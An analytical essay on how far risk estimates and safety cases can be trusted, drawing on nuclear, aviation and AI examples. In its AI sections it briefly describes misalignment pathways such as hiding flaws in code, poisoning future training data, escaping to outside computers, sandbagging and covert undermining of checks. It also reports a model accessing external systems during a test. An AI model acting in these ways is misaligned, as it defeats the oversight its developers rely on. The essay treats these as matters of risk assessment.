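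Five is the right number of meltdowns for calculating the average risk per reactor, since each of those cores melted. The clustering at Fukushima only makes this average less certain than it would be with five separate accidents. The objection about design is stronger, because an estimate for one kind of reactor doesn't predict the risk for every other kind. Still, the tsunami was a common cause that defeated several safety measures at once, and multiplying small probabilities is most misleading in such cases.

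The study did better at identifying what could go wrong. It drew attention to small leaks and operator error, both of which contributed to the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. In 1978, an official review led by the physicist Harold Lewis could not determine whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that it had greatly understated their uncertainty.

### The Nimrod safety case

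An analysis can also fail because the people writing it already believe the system is safe. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The fire probably started when fuel reached a very hot air duct. The contractor BAE Systems had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet that was supposed to find this kind of danger.

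Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They therefore treated the safety case as paperwork to document that belief. BAE Systems left more than 40% of the hazards "open", with work on them unfinished, but presented the task as complete. Neither the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft nor its independent adviser, QinetiQ, caught the problem.

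This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. NASA's managers had reasoned similarly when they treated earlier flights with eroded seals as evidence that the next flight would be safe. A long record is useful evidence, but the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case treated its record as a reason not to look very hard for hazards, when it should have been only one input.

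### Looking beyond famous accidents

The Shuttle, Fukushima and the Nimrod are famous because something went wrong, so they are a biased sample. If 1,000 plants each had a true accident risk of 1 in 10,000 per year, and their engineers had estimated it perfectly, there would still be about three accidents over 30 years. Each would prompt an inquiry into the engineers' apparent error, and nobody would investigate the other 997 plants. Comparisons that include systems that had no accidents are much better evidence, but few exist.

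Cross and Vesely's *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* concludes that new rockets have failed significantly more often on their early flights than risk analyses predicted. It attributes this to analysts modelling a mature vehicle, from which testing and early flights have already removed many of the faults. This pattern makes it unlikely that the Shuttle was just an unlucky case.

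Estimates of routine human error have held up better. Boring and colleagues describe a study by Barry Kirwan in which 30 analysts, ten for each of three methods, estimated the probabilities of 30 errors. Nearly all of the errors had known true rates from real plants or simulators. On average, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of 10 of the true value. Boring and colleagues consider this quite precise, and it probably is for ranking problems. But if a plant is supposed to be ten times safer than its target, underestimating its risk by more than a factor of 10 eliminates the entire margin. The analysts were also poor at judging their own accuracy, though they were underconfident as often as overconfident.

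Kirwan's tasks resembled routine maintenance and did not include diagnosing an accident as it happens, where performance is probably harder to predict. In a study by Bernhard Zimolong, 48 people ran a simulated factory and made errors 2.9% of the time. Two standard methods gave close estimates of 3.7% and about 2%. However, when judges ranked twelve versions of the task by difficulty, their rankings agreed only weakly with the actual error rates. The judges were not experts, but the result is a reason not to assume that rankings are always reliable.

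There is much less evidence for the validity of risk analysis as a whole than its widespread use would suggest. Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers, in *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis*, note that there is little academic research on whether such analyses are valid. Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014), in *Fixing the cracks in the crystal ball*, find insufficient evidence that quantitative risk assessment in general is fit for purpose. Defenders often blame failures on poor execution, but Rae and colleagues reply that this defence helps only if there is a robust way to spot the flaws in a particular analysis. The Shuttle managers' estimate was obviously flawed in retrospect, but some of the ASSURANCE teams must also have been badly wrong, and it is much harder to tell which.

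### Why aviation did better

Commercial aviation is the best counterexample. Airlines operate tens of millions of flights a year, and in a typical year only a handful end in fatal accidents. Certification rules require extremely low failure rates, and aircraft have mostly met them. Bloomfield and Rushby say that no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to verify that a system met its safety requirements. They describe the verification methods as quite elementary, mostly code reviews, automated code checks, and testing, but say the industry knows how to apply them.

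Frequent use is a large part of the explanation. A popular airliner can accumulate millions of flight hours in a year, so a fault that appears once in a million hours soon shows up. The Shuttle, by contrast, made 135 flights in 30 years. When an airliner crashes, independent investigators look for the cause and publish what they find, and regulators can then require changes to every aircraft of the same type. Designs also change slowly, with each new model keeping much of what worked in the previous one, so the older model's record is still informative about the new one.

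Aviation's remaining failures show the limits of these advantages. Bloomfield and Rushby trace them to flawed requirements, which the engineers met but which overlooked or misjudged a danger. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a fault in a single sensor could make new software called MCAS push the nose down, and the safety analysis had not dealt properly with that possibility. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The 737 family had been flying for half a century, but its record provided little evidence about the safety of software that earlier versions did not have.

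AI models are used even more often than airliners, so common faults should show up quickly. But developers often replace a model within months, and AI has no established equivalent of public air accident investigations. A good record for one model may therefore be as poor a guide to its successor as the older 737s' record was to MCAS.

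## How are safety margins and safety cases for AI systems built?

Most safety arguments for AI models start from test scores but differ in how they draw conclusions about harm from them. A developer can set a limit and keep the model's score some distance below it, or argue that a model that fails the tests cannot do serious damage. Analysts can also simulate attacks using experts' estimates, or break the risk into factors and rate each one in words. All of these methods require people to judge how the tests relate to the real world, because there is very little data on that relationship.

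### Capability thresholds and buffers

In 2023, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea of basing a safety policy on capability thresholds. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, developers typically test their models during training and both before and after deployment.

A buffer below the threshold has to cover at least the model's improvement between tests and any abilities that the testers failed to draw out. Suppose experts decide that a model becomes dangerous when it scores 80% on a set of hacking tasks. If scores have been rising by 3 percentage points a month and the developer tests every four months, a model could gain 12 points before the next test. If skilled users usually get 10 points more out of a model than the testers did, the developer should act at 58%. The developer can estimate the 12 and the 10 from records, but the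 80 is the experts' opinion. If the danger starts at 60% instead, the buffer is only 2 points rather than 22.

Developers largely use judgement to set the size of the gap, as with Google's adjustable alert thresholds. In METR's (2025) example framework for companies that follow the European Union's rules, developers apply safety margins "based on uncertainty levels". That principle is reasonable, but a developer would still have to turn it into a number of points on a test.

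In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A developer that reasons this way compares the threshold with the highest ability the model might plausibly have, rather than the best estimate of its ability, so it has to act sooner when testers know less. This works only if the testers' range of plausible abilities reflects their real uncertainty, and people's ranges are usually too narrow.

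Buffers are supposed to give developers time to prepare safeguards before a model needs them. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to strengthen its safeguards, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during a cyber test. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company was also rewriting its safety rules. A developer that has to stop training to build safeguards has probably used up its buffer.

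Tests can also become too easy for the models they measure. Axios quotes Anthropic as saying it is less confident than before in its assessment of an internal model because its most concrete tests no longer capture increases in ability. Once models get nearly everything right, a test cannot show how far apart they are in ability, or how far each is from a threshold higher than the test can measure.

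### What the EU code says about margins

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks specific to those models. In July 2025 the European Commission released a code of practice that explains how to comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the code is voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on safety margins.

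Developers that sign the code must define measurable tiers of risk for each of the main dangers. The tiers must describe what a model can do, and at least one must be above any the model has reached. The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin", and may proceed only if it is.

The margin has to be appropriate for the risk. It must allow for changes in the source of the risk, such as a model becoming more capable after the assessment, and for safeguards failing because someone bypasses or disables them. It must also allow for weaknesses in the assessment itself. The code's two examples are testers failing to draw out a model's full abilities and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments".

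That last phrase brings calibration into the code, and a developer could apply it literally. Suppose that after each of ten past assessments, users got higher scores from the model than the testers had, by an average of 12 points with a standard deviation of 5. If these shortfalls follow a bell curve, a margin of about 22 points would have a 95% chance of covering the next one. Twelve of those points cover the average shortfall, and the other ten allow for variation and the small sample. However, ten comparable assessments are hard to get when models and tests change every few months. The code mentions historical accuracy only as an example, so a developer can probably satisfy the wording without any such calculation.

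The code doesn't set a minimum size or a unit for the margin. Developers may express their risk estimates in numbers or in words such as "moderate" and "critical". But they must explain their margins to the AI Office, the EU body that receives their reports, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold.

The code also requires developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached, and they can give a range of dates or a probability distribution. This requirement may prove more useful for checking margins because people will be able to compare these forecasts with what happens, unlike estimates of the chance of a catastrophe. After a few years, the comparisons could provide some of the historical record that the margin is meant to reflect.

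### Arguing that a model is unable to do harm

An inability case is a safety case which argues that a model cannot do a certain kind of harm, even with no safeguards. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) wrote a template for an inability case about cyberattacks. They worked at the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and the Centre for the Governance of AI. They chose inability because it is the simplest and best understood kind of argument. The template sets out what a developer would have to show, but contains no results for a real model.

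The template's main claim is that releasing a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It divides the risk into conventional attacks, which resemble known ones, and novel attacks, which don't. Because testers can't test for attacks that nobody has thought of, the developer has to show that it would notice them after release, revise the safety case and take the model offline quickly if necessary.

For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models that each combine a type of attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a person with no technical expertise tries to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, and the developer claims that the AI model cannot raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. Developers need to test at least the easiest harmful scenarios, on the assumption that a model that fails at those is unlikely to be dangerous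 in others. This assumption is less reliable for AI models than for people, because a model could fail an easy task and still succeed at a harder one.

Testers cannot let a model attack a real power grid, so they use proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that should predict performance on the dangerous one. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, hacking puzzles in which the solver has to find a hidden piece of text. They are easy to grade because the solver either finds the text or does not.

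To turn scores into a claim about attackers, testers also need to know how people do on the same puzzles. Ideally, they would test non-experts and apprentices who have only internet search. Suppose non-experts solve 10% of the puzzles and apprentices solve 40%. A score of 15% by non-experts using the model would support the claim, and a score of 45% would refute it. But volunteers may be less determined than real attackers. Goemans and colleagues also say that a lack of reliable data on how much AI helps people makes an inability case less credible.

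| Step | Example of a claim | Evidence | What people still have to judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main claim | The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | The claims below | How much risk is acceptable |
| Risk model | It cannot raise a non-expert to an apprentice's level | Earlier research, outside review | Whether the list of scenarios is complete |
| Proxy tasks | It scores below the apprentice level on hacking puzzles | Experiments with people, expert estimates | Whether the puzzles resemble real attacks |
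| Test conditions | Automated tests and tests with human users cover the ways people could use it | Expert input | Whether other conditions matter |
| Result | It stayed below the threshold | Scores, independent review | Whether the testers drew out its full ability |

The argument uses numbers mainly in its lower-level claims, as test scores and the thresholds for those scores. Numbers have less influence on the higher-level claims about which attacks matter and how well the puzzles represent those attacks.

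A low score is good evidence only if the testers tried hard enough, and how hard they have to try depends on the attacker. Under the most demanding standard, testers give the model extra tools and further training until more effort brings little improvement. Even then, a hostile government might have a private database of software weaknesses to train the model on. Goemans and colleagues suggest sufficiently conservative thresholds as a remedy, so their inability case includes a capability threshold with a buffer, which leaves the problem of deciding how large the buffer should be.

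The model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. Developers now take the possibility more seriously, and Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report lists sandbagging on safety research as one way a model could contribute to a catastrophe.

The template lists defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a step in its argument. For example, commercial pressure could lead testers to choose tasks that the model does poorly on, and developers have strong reasons not to withdraw a product even when the safety case is failing. The template also gives no evidence for three of its claims. The first, that every attack is either conventional or novel, is true by definition. The second is that the quality of the proxies depends only on the choice of tasks and the scoring thresholds,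 and the third is that only weak testing or sandbagging could make a score too low. Either of these last two could be false. Goemans and colleagues think that dealing with doubts about completeness is perhaps the core challenge for AI safety cases.

Goemans and colleagues did not set a numerical limit on risk. They say that nobody can reliably evaluate such a limit for advanced AI, and that connecting test scores to one would suggest a rigour that is "not within reach". This is an honest choice, but it means that the finished case does not show how far the model is from being unacceptably dangerous. The template also treats each claim as either true or false. They suggest that developers could later assign probabilities to the claims and combine them, but this raises other difficulties.

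AI developers still fall short of the standard of older industries. UK nuclear engineers have used safety cases since 1965, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) stresses that a traditional safety case begins at the start of development and continues until the system goes out of service. The cyber template is mainly for deciding whether to release a finished model, although it includes a procedure for revisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* goes further in one respect because it also covers some models used only inside the company, where the danger is that a model gets around human oversight. But OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 still call safety cases an aspiration.

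An inability case, which argues that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, also stops working once the model gains them. A developer that cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities, for example, has to argue instead that its safeguards will hold or that the model will behave well even if it could cause harm. Both claims are harder to test with puzzles.

### Simulating an attack

A threshold or an inability case can indicate that a model is on the safe side of a limit, but neither estimates how much harm to expect. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has tried to estimate this using methods from industries such as nuclear power. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) defines risk as how often someone starts a harmful chain of events, times the chance that the whole chain succeeds, times the harm if it does. For cyberattacks,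 it splits the frequency into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes per year.

Analysts first choose scenarios and estimate the damage attackers would do without AI, using past cases and reports on known threats. They break each attack into steps with the help of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so small improvements at each step multiply. If an attack has five steps and each has a 40% chance of success once the previous one has worked, the whole attack succeeds about 1% of the time. If AI raises each chance to 44%, the attack succeeds about 1.6% of the time, an increase of about 60%.

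The table continues this invented example and adds modest increases in the other factors.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attackers | 200 | 240 | 1.2 times |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 20 | 30 | 1.5 times |
| Chance of success | 1% | 1.6% | 1.6 times |
| Damage per successful attack | $100,000 | $120,000 | 1.2 times |
| Expected damage per year | $4 million | about $14 million | about 3.5 times |

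Real data can support much of the "without AI" column. For the "with AI" column, experts consider how well a model does on a standard test, then estimate a most likely value and a range for each factor if attackers had that model. They have to use judgement because no test measures how many more people would take up ransomware if it became easier.

A Monte Carlo simulation then combines the estimates. For each expert, it repeatedly draws a random value for each factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values together. Pooling all the results gives a distribution of possible damage, much as averaging the experts' probability distributions would.

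In the simulation, uncertainty about each factor compounds into much greater uncertainty about annual damage. Suppose an expert is 90% sure that each of the four factors in the example is within a factor of 3 of the stated value. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for annual damage runs from about $1.5 million to about $124 million. If the expert's 90% ranges contain the truth only half the time, as in a typical calibration study, the corrected range runs from about $65,000 to about $3 billion. Running the simulation can't show which range is right, because its output depends on the ranges entered.

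### What SaferAI's experts estimated

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine attack scenarios, using two cybersecurity tests, Cybench and BountyBench. An earlier study had used only Cybench. For one scenario, nine human experts made estimates, discussed their disagreements with a facilitator and then estimated again. SaferAI also had language models play the part of experts to produce estimates for many more factors. One human expert checked these estimates for implausible values.

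The human experts differed greatly in how confident they felt about judging their own uncertainty. Their estimates also varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than for probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 1 while the number of attackers has no such limit. This smaller spread does not show that the probabilities are more reliable for setting a safety margin, because the margin depends on the ratio between estimates. Two experts who put the chance of a successful attack at 0.1% and 1% are less than one percentage point apart, but their estimates of expected damage will differ by a factor of ten if their other estimates match.

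The spread also grew as the test tasks got harder, so experts agreed least about the most capable models, for which a developer or regulator would most want a reliable number.

The language models gave probabilities close to the humans', but they often predicted much smaller increases in quantities and a lower total risk. They also gave narrower ranges than the humans, especially for more capable AI, which is worrying because human experts' ranges are generally too narrow already. The language models may have relevant information that the humans lack, but agreement between the two groups on probabilities would not show that either is well calibrated.

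In the models, the best AI systems of the time increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. AI seemed to help attackers make more attempts and also to succeed more often or do more damage, and the mix of these effects varied between scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions, and present them mainly so that other experts can see where they disagree.

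In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues argue more optimistically that giving ranges for every factor and running them through a simulation lets analysts reach overall conclusions with high confidence. That is true only for modest conclusions. A very wide distribution of damage can support high confidence that annual damage will exceed some small amount, but a developer who wants to show that damage will stay below a limit needs the upper end of the range, which depends most on experts' guesses. The range also does not reflect any scenario the analysts left out.

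A better argument for using numbers is that people can check them. If a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the actual total hardly changes, something is wrong with the model, whereas a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" could fit almost any outcome. But there is little data so far on harm that can be traced directly to AI. A rise in cybercrime could also have other causes, so even a correct prediction would only weakly support the model.

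Other researchers have started from incidents instead of experts' estimates of frequency. Murray and colleagues describe a study by Rodriguez and colleagues that drew on more than 12,000 AI-powered cyber incidents. Experts identified the steps that take at least 10% of an attacker's resources, and the researchers measured how much AI reduces the resources needed for those steps. This shows where AI helps attackers most, but someone would still have to judge how many more attacks would result.

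### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 also multiplies factors, but it rates them in words. Its most formal part deals with misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. A model with broad access inside an organisation could make a later catastrophe more likely by tampering with the organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. The report identifies eight pathways to such harm, including hiding flaws in code, corrupting the training data of future models, and escaping to computers that Anthropic does not control.

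The report covers Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2. It defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misalignment in these models remaining after safeguards. Anthropic focuses mainly on misalignment that arises naturally and leads to harm along one of the eight pathways. It rates the risk from all other pathways as low, largely because it looked for more and considers its list sufficient. It also rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, because creating it undetected would be difficult and few people would have a motive to do so.

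For the main part, Anthropic separates misalignment it already knows about from severe misalignment that it may have missed. The unknown kind could be pervasive, affecting a model's behaviour in most situations, or appear only in particular contexts. The calculation for each has the same form:

risk = probability that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

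For known misalignment, the probability is high because Anthropic has observed examples. Anthropic rates the expected harm as low because the models seem to have been trying too hard to complete their tasks, and it also rates the unmitigated fraction as low. For unknown pervasive misalignment, it rates the probability as very low and the unmitigated fraction as only somewhat low, and does not rate the harm. For severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts, it rates both the expected harm and the unmitigated fraction as low.

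Anthropic attaches no probabilities to these words, so nobody can carry out the multiplication. For unknown pervasive misalignment, a reader who takes "very low" to mean 1 in 100 and "somewhat low" to mean 1 in 3 gets a product of 1 in 300. Another reader, who takes them to mean 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10, gets 1 in 100,000. Both could agree with every rating in the report and still have risk estimates that differ by a factor of more than 300.

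To make verbal estimates of likelihood less vague, Wisakanto and colleagues propose that analysts choose from a set of levels, each with a defined range of odds (as summarised by Murray and colleagues). The ranges are wide enough to avoid false precision, but readers can still tell whether two analysts disagree.

The factors are also less separate than the formula suggests. Anthropic's central claim is that its models probably have no strong "covert capabilities", meaning that they can't deliberately undermine the checks it relies on. Several other claims depend on this one, because finding no sign of severe misalignment is reassuring only if the checks would have revealed one. If the central claim is wrong, both factors rise together, because severe misalignment becomes more likely and safeguards become less likely to stop it.

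As part of its evidence, Anthropic argues that it trained earlier, less capable models in similar ways and did not find severe pervasive misalignment in them. It also deliberately trained some models to be misaligned, and their bad behaviour was easy to notice. For misalignment that appears only in some contexts, Anthropic argues in part that current models aren't yet capable enough to do everything a catastrophe would require. This inability argument will weaken as models improve.

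The formula makes the argument clearer even without numbers. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) presented its argument about sabotage as a series of claims, starting with what experience with earlier models would lead one to expect and then turning to the results of alignment tests. The August version makes it easier to see which factor each claim supports, and therefore which ratings a critic would have to challenge.

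Anthropic also combined its ratings into an overall one. In an April update on the model Mythos Preview, it judged the overall risk to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August it raised the rating for misalignment to "low". According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic thought its arguments would probably still support "very low" but chose the higher rating because of its uncertainty. That extra step is a safety margin in the sense of a reserve, the kind of allowance for weak assessments that the EU code asks for. But neither rating has a number, so the step could mean a doubling of the estimated risk or a hundredfold increase.

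## How much confidence can a safety case as a whole carry?

A safety case with many steps usually deserves much less confidence than any one of them, because one false step can undermine the conclusion. If assessors are 99% sure of each of 100 independent steps, they should be only about 37% sure that all 100 are true. Separate arguments for the same claim can restore some of the lost confidence, but showing that they are independent is hard. Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate a single confidence figure for a whole case, but there is little evidence so far that any of them is accurate.

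### Adding up small doubts

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) calculated the confidence in a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks. They started from the template by Goemans and colleagues, which relies on monitoring to deal with new kinds of attack, and added invented details. In their version, the developer claims that it could notice such an attack and take its AI model offline within seven days. It supports this with three narrower claims: that monitoring detects every new kind of attack within a day, that staff revise the safety case within five days, and that the developer switches the model off within one more day.

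Each of these three claims needs some evidence and an assumption that the evidence is relevant, which makes six components. For example, a successful shutdown drill supports the last claim only if people would act the same way in a real emergency. The seventh component is an assumption that the three activities follow each other without delay.

All seven have to hold. If they are independent, confidence in the whole is the product of the confidence in each. At 99.3% each, that is:

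0.993⁷ ≈ 0.952

The other method adds up the doubts. Each component has a 0.7% chance of being false, so confidence in the whole is at least:

1 − (7 × 0.007) = 0.951

Assessors therefore need to be about 99.3% sure of every component to be 95% sure of the whole. Barrett and colleagues say that both methods assume the components are independent, but adding the doubts does not require this. The chance that at least one component is false cannot exceed the sum of each component's chance of being false, so the sum gives a worst case.

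The two methods give similar results when doubts are small and differ more when they are large. As an illustration, Barrett and colleagues used less favourable probabilities, such as 60% for the monitoring evidence. Multiplying these gave about 20% confidence, while adding up the doubts gave more than 100%, which left no confidence.

| Components | Confidence in the whole if each is at 99% (product) | Same, by sum of doubts | Needed in each for 95% overall (product) |
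| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 93% | 93% | 99.3% |
| 20 | 82% | 80% | 99.7% |
| 100 | 37% | 0% | 99.95% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0% | 99.99% |

Real cases can be larger still. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) says that an argument might contain thousands of steps and references to evidence. The arithmetic also usually gives a developer a lower figure for splitting one vague step into five explicit ones, each slightly doubtful, even though this makes the argument better.

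Few claims about AI models deserve 99.3% confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the usual tests, such as random testing and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave), provide "very low confidence" because nobody understands in detail how the models work. Most experts are also poorly calibrated, so assessors probably can't tell 99.3% from 97%. If confidence in each component were 97%, confidence in the seven-part fragment would be only 81%.

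### Shared errors and independent arguments

The seven components probably share some causes of error. Barrett and colleagues note that the same budget and the same team might support monitoring, revision and shutdown. When every component has to hold, shared causes raise confidence in the whole case because the failures overlap. If the seven components always failed together, confidence in the whole would be 99.3%, the same as for one of them. The true figure is between that and 95.1%, assuming the assessors were right about each component.

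Shared causes have the opposite effect when several arguments support the same claim, because the claim loses its support only if all of them are wrong. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives an example in which engineers want to show that a program contains no dormant code that a fault could activate. Testing makes them 95% confident, and automated analysis of the code makes them 90% confident. If the two methods fail independently, the chance that both are wrong is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%, and confidence rises to 99.5%. If the analysis only rules out problems that testing has already ruled out, confidence stays at 95%.

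Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply the 99.5% by the engineers' confidence that the two methods are different enough. If that confidence is 90%, the result is 89.5%, which is lower than testing alone provided. This seems too harsh, since it treats both methods as worthless if they overlap. Engineers who would rely on testing alone in that case should be about 99% confident.

A small weakness shared by two arguments can make it much more likely that both are wrong. A developer might use both automated tests and trials with human users to argue that a model cannot help attackers, but both would mislead if the model hid its abilities. If each argument has a 5% chance of being wrong, and one percentage point of that comes from hidden abilities, the chance that both are wrong is about 1.2%, compared with 0.25% if they were independent. Adding more arguments with the same weakness could not bring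 the chance that all of them are wrong below 1%.

How the claims fit together can matter more than the confidence in each. Bloomfield and Rushby apply several formulas to three claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

| How the three claims relate to the conclusion | Confidence in the conclusion |
| --- | --- |
| All must hold, worst case (sum of doubts) | 55% |
| All must hold and they are independent (product) | 61% |
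| All must hold, and the second and third rise to 89% and 95% if the earlier ones are true | 76% |
| Each covers a separate, equal share of the concerns (average) | 85% |
| They all address the same concerns (highest value) | 90% |
| They are independent arguments for the same conclusion | 99.7% |

The remaining doubt ranges from 45% to 0.3%, so the choice of formula largely determines the result. The average is the easiest formula to misuse. It works if the claims cover different operating conditions and only one condition will occur, as when an aircraft flies either by day or by night. But if the conclusion is that engineers have dealt with every hazard, failing to deal with even one makes it false, and averaging hides this.

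Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend the product and the sum of doubts, but they no longer recommend either for general use because both give very low confidence almost regardless of how the argument is built. They made an exception when they reworked the shutdown example, where they consider the product exactly right because each step depends on the one before. The demanding figure of 99.3% therefore still applies despite their change of method.

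### Language models as the experts

Every formula needs someone to supply the starting probabilities. Barrett and colleagues tried a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. Instead of human experts, they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, and told them to play 40 different roles, such as economist or policy analyst.

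Each copy gave a probability. If the standard deviation of the answers was below 10 percentage points, the procedure stopped. Otherwise the copies received a summary and answered again, for up to five rounds. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to copies whose answers had changed least between rounds.

The researchers tested the procedure on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended and resolved by the time of the test. The model's probabilities were better calibrated than those of the human forecasters, even though the humans had more recent information. But the model also gave less extreme probabilities, and a forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. For example, if 40% of the questions resolved as "yes", answering 40% to all of them would be perfectly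 calibrated but would give no information about which ones were more likely.

The copies tended to disagree more on the questions they got wrong. Barrett and colleagues call this a strong tendency, but the p-value was 0.053, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Even if the pattern is real, agreement among the copies is weak evidence of accuracy. They have the same training, so they are likely to make the same mistakes, and showing them each other's answers makes their answers more likely to converge. Agreement did not predict performance even in Cooke's human panels, which were more varied.

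The researchers then asked the model how likely each of eight defeaters from the cyber template was. It put seven between 62% and 73%, including the possibility that serious attacks stay undisclosed. It gave 19% to the eighth, that models scheme and get around further training meant to draw out their abilities. If the eight were independent, the chance that none holds would be about 1 in 3,700. Barrett and colleagues expect that developers could remove most of these doubts with more work, so these estimates don't apply to a finished case.

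When they repeated the procedure ten times, the results varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points (one standard deviation), which they present as an advantage. But Graydon and Holloway had already pointed out that a method which always reports "medium" confidence would be perfectly repeatable and measure nothing. The defeaters are also much vaguer than the Metaculus questions. A statement such as "evaluators may bias tasks under pressure" is hard to score, so good forecasts on Metaculus are little evidence that 66% is the right probability for it.

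### When the argument itself may be wrong

If a safety case contains its own calculation of risk, the correction for flawed arguments by Ord and colleagues applies to it. An argument can be flawed because the underlying theory is wrong, the model fits the problem badly, or someone made a mistake in the calculation. If a developer puts the risk of a catastrophe at 1 in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed and a 1% risk of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is:

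(0.99 × 0.000001) + (0.01 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0001

That is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the developer's figure. To cut the overall risk to 2 in a million, the developer would have to reduce the chance of a flawed argument to 1 in 10,000. If the case had seven components, each could then have only about a 1 in 70,000 chance of being false, based on the sum of doubts.

Ord and colleagues used risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk in which the physicist Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Physicists may have excellent reasons to think a disaster impossible, but nobody can be sure enough of the argument for such a small number to treat it as the actual risk.

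The hardest number to estimate is the risk if the argument is flawed. In the example above, raising it from 1% to 10% increases the overall risk to 1 in 1,000, while lowering it to 1 in 10,000 reduces the overall risk to 2 in a million. The safety case can't supply this number, because it depends on what happens if the case is wrong. Many mistakes would be harmless, so the risk could be low. Assessors have to look at other evidence, such as how similar systems have performed or whether other safeguards would limit the damage.

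Bloomfield and Rushby recommend essentially the same formula, which they call "chain of confidence", and cite guidance on software for nuclear plants. The formula also helps explain the choice Barrett and colleagues describe between a strong claim held with less confidence and a weaker claim held with more. If the risk is 1% when the argument is flawed, a claimed risk of 1 in a million held with 99% confidence implies about the same overall risk as a claimed risk of 1 in 10,000 held with 99.9% confidence. That overall risk is about 1 in 10,000, so the weaker claim looks worse but is much closer to it.

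### Methods that gave implausible answers

Graydon and Holloway, two NASA researchers, examined twelve methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments. The inventors had usually shown only that their method gave a plausible answer in one example. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the examples where they could and then changed the inputs, mostly to extreme values. They found implausible results for nine methods. Of the other three, two had no worked example that they could reproduce, and the third had an example poorly suited to such tests.

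Some methods can give a whole argument a high score even when the evidence for one part of it is very poor. In a test of one method, an argument covered 21 hazards, and the evidence that engineers had eliminated one of them was very poor. The score for the whole argument fell only from 0.80 to 0.77. When Graydon and Holloway relabelled 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, the score dropped to 0.08, although neither the system nor the evidence about its behaviour had changed.

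In another method, doubts about whether the list of hazards was complete barely changed the result. It gave 90% confidence that the system was safe when confidence in the list's completeness was 99.9%, and still gave 86% when that confidence was only 0.1%. A further method assessed records of hazards using a checklist, with questions such as whether a different person had checked the work and whether there was information on the staff's competence. Two engineers known to be incompetent could receive the highest score, because their long history of failure counted as information on their competence.

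A method could give silly answers in extreme cases and good ones in ordinary cases, so these tests do not show that the methods usually fail. Graydon and Holloway put the burden of proof on the inventors, and the evidence they found was thin. One team tested its method on 31 master's students, apparently using the same answers to set the method's parameters and to judge its accuracy. Another asked 21 safety experts whether its method would make assessments more accurate, and 13 said it would. Graydon and Holloway suggest better tests, such as checking whether systems with higher calculated confidence later have fewer accidents.

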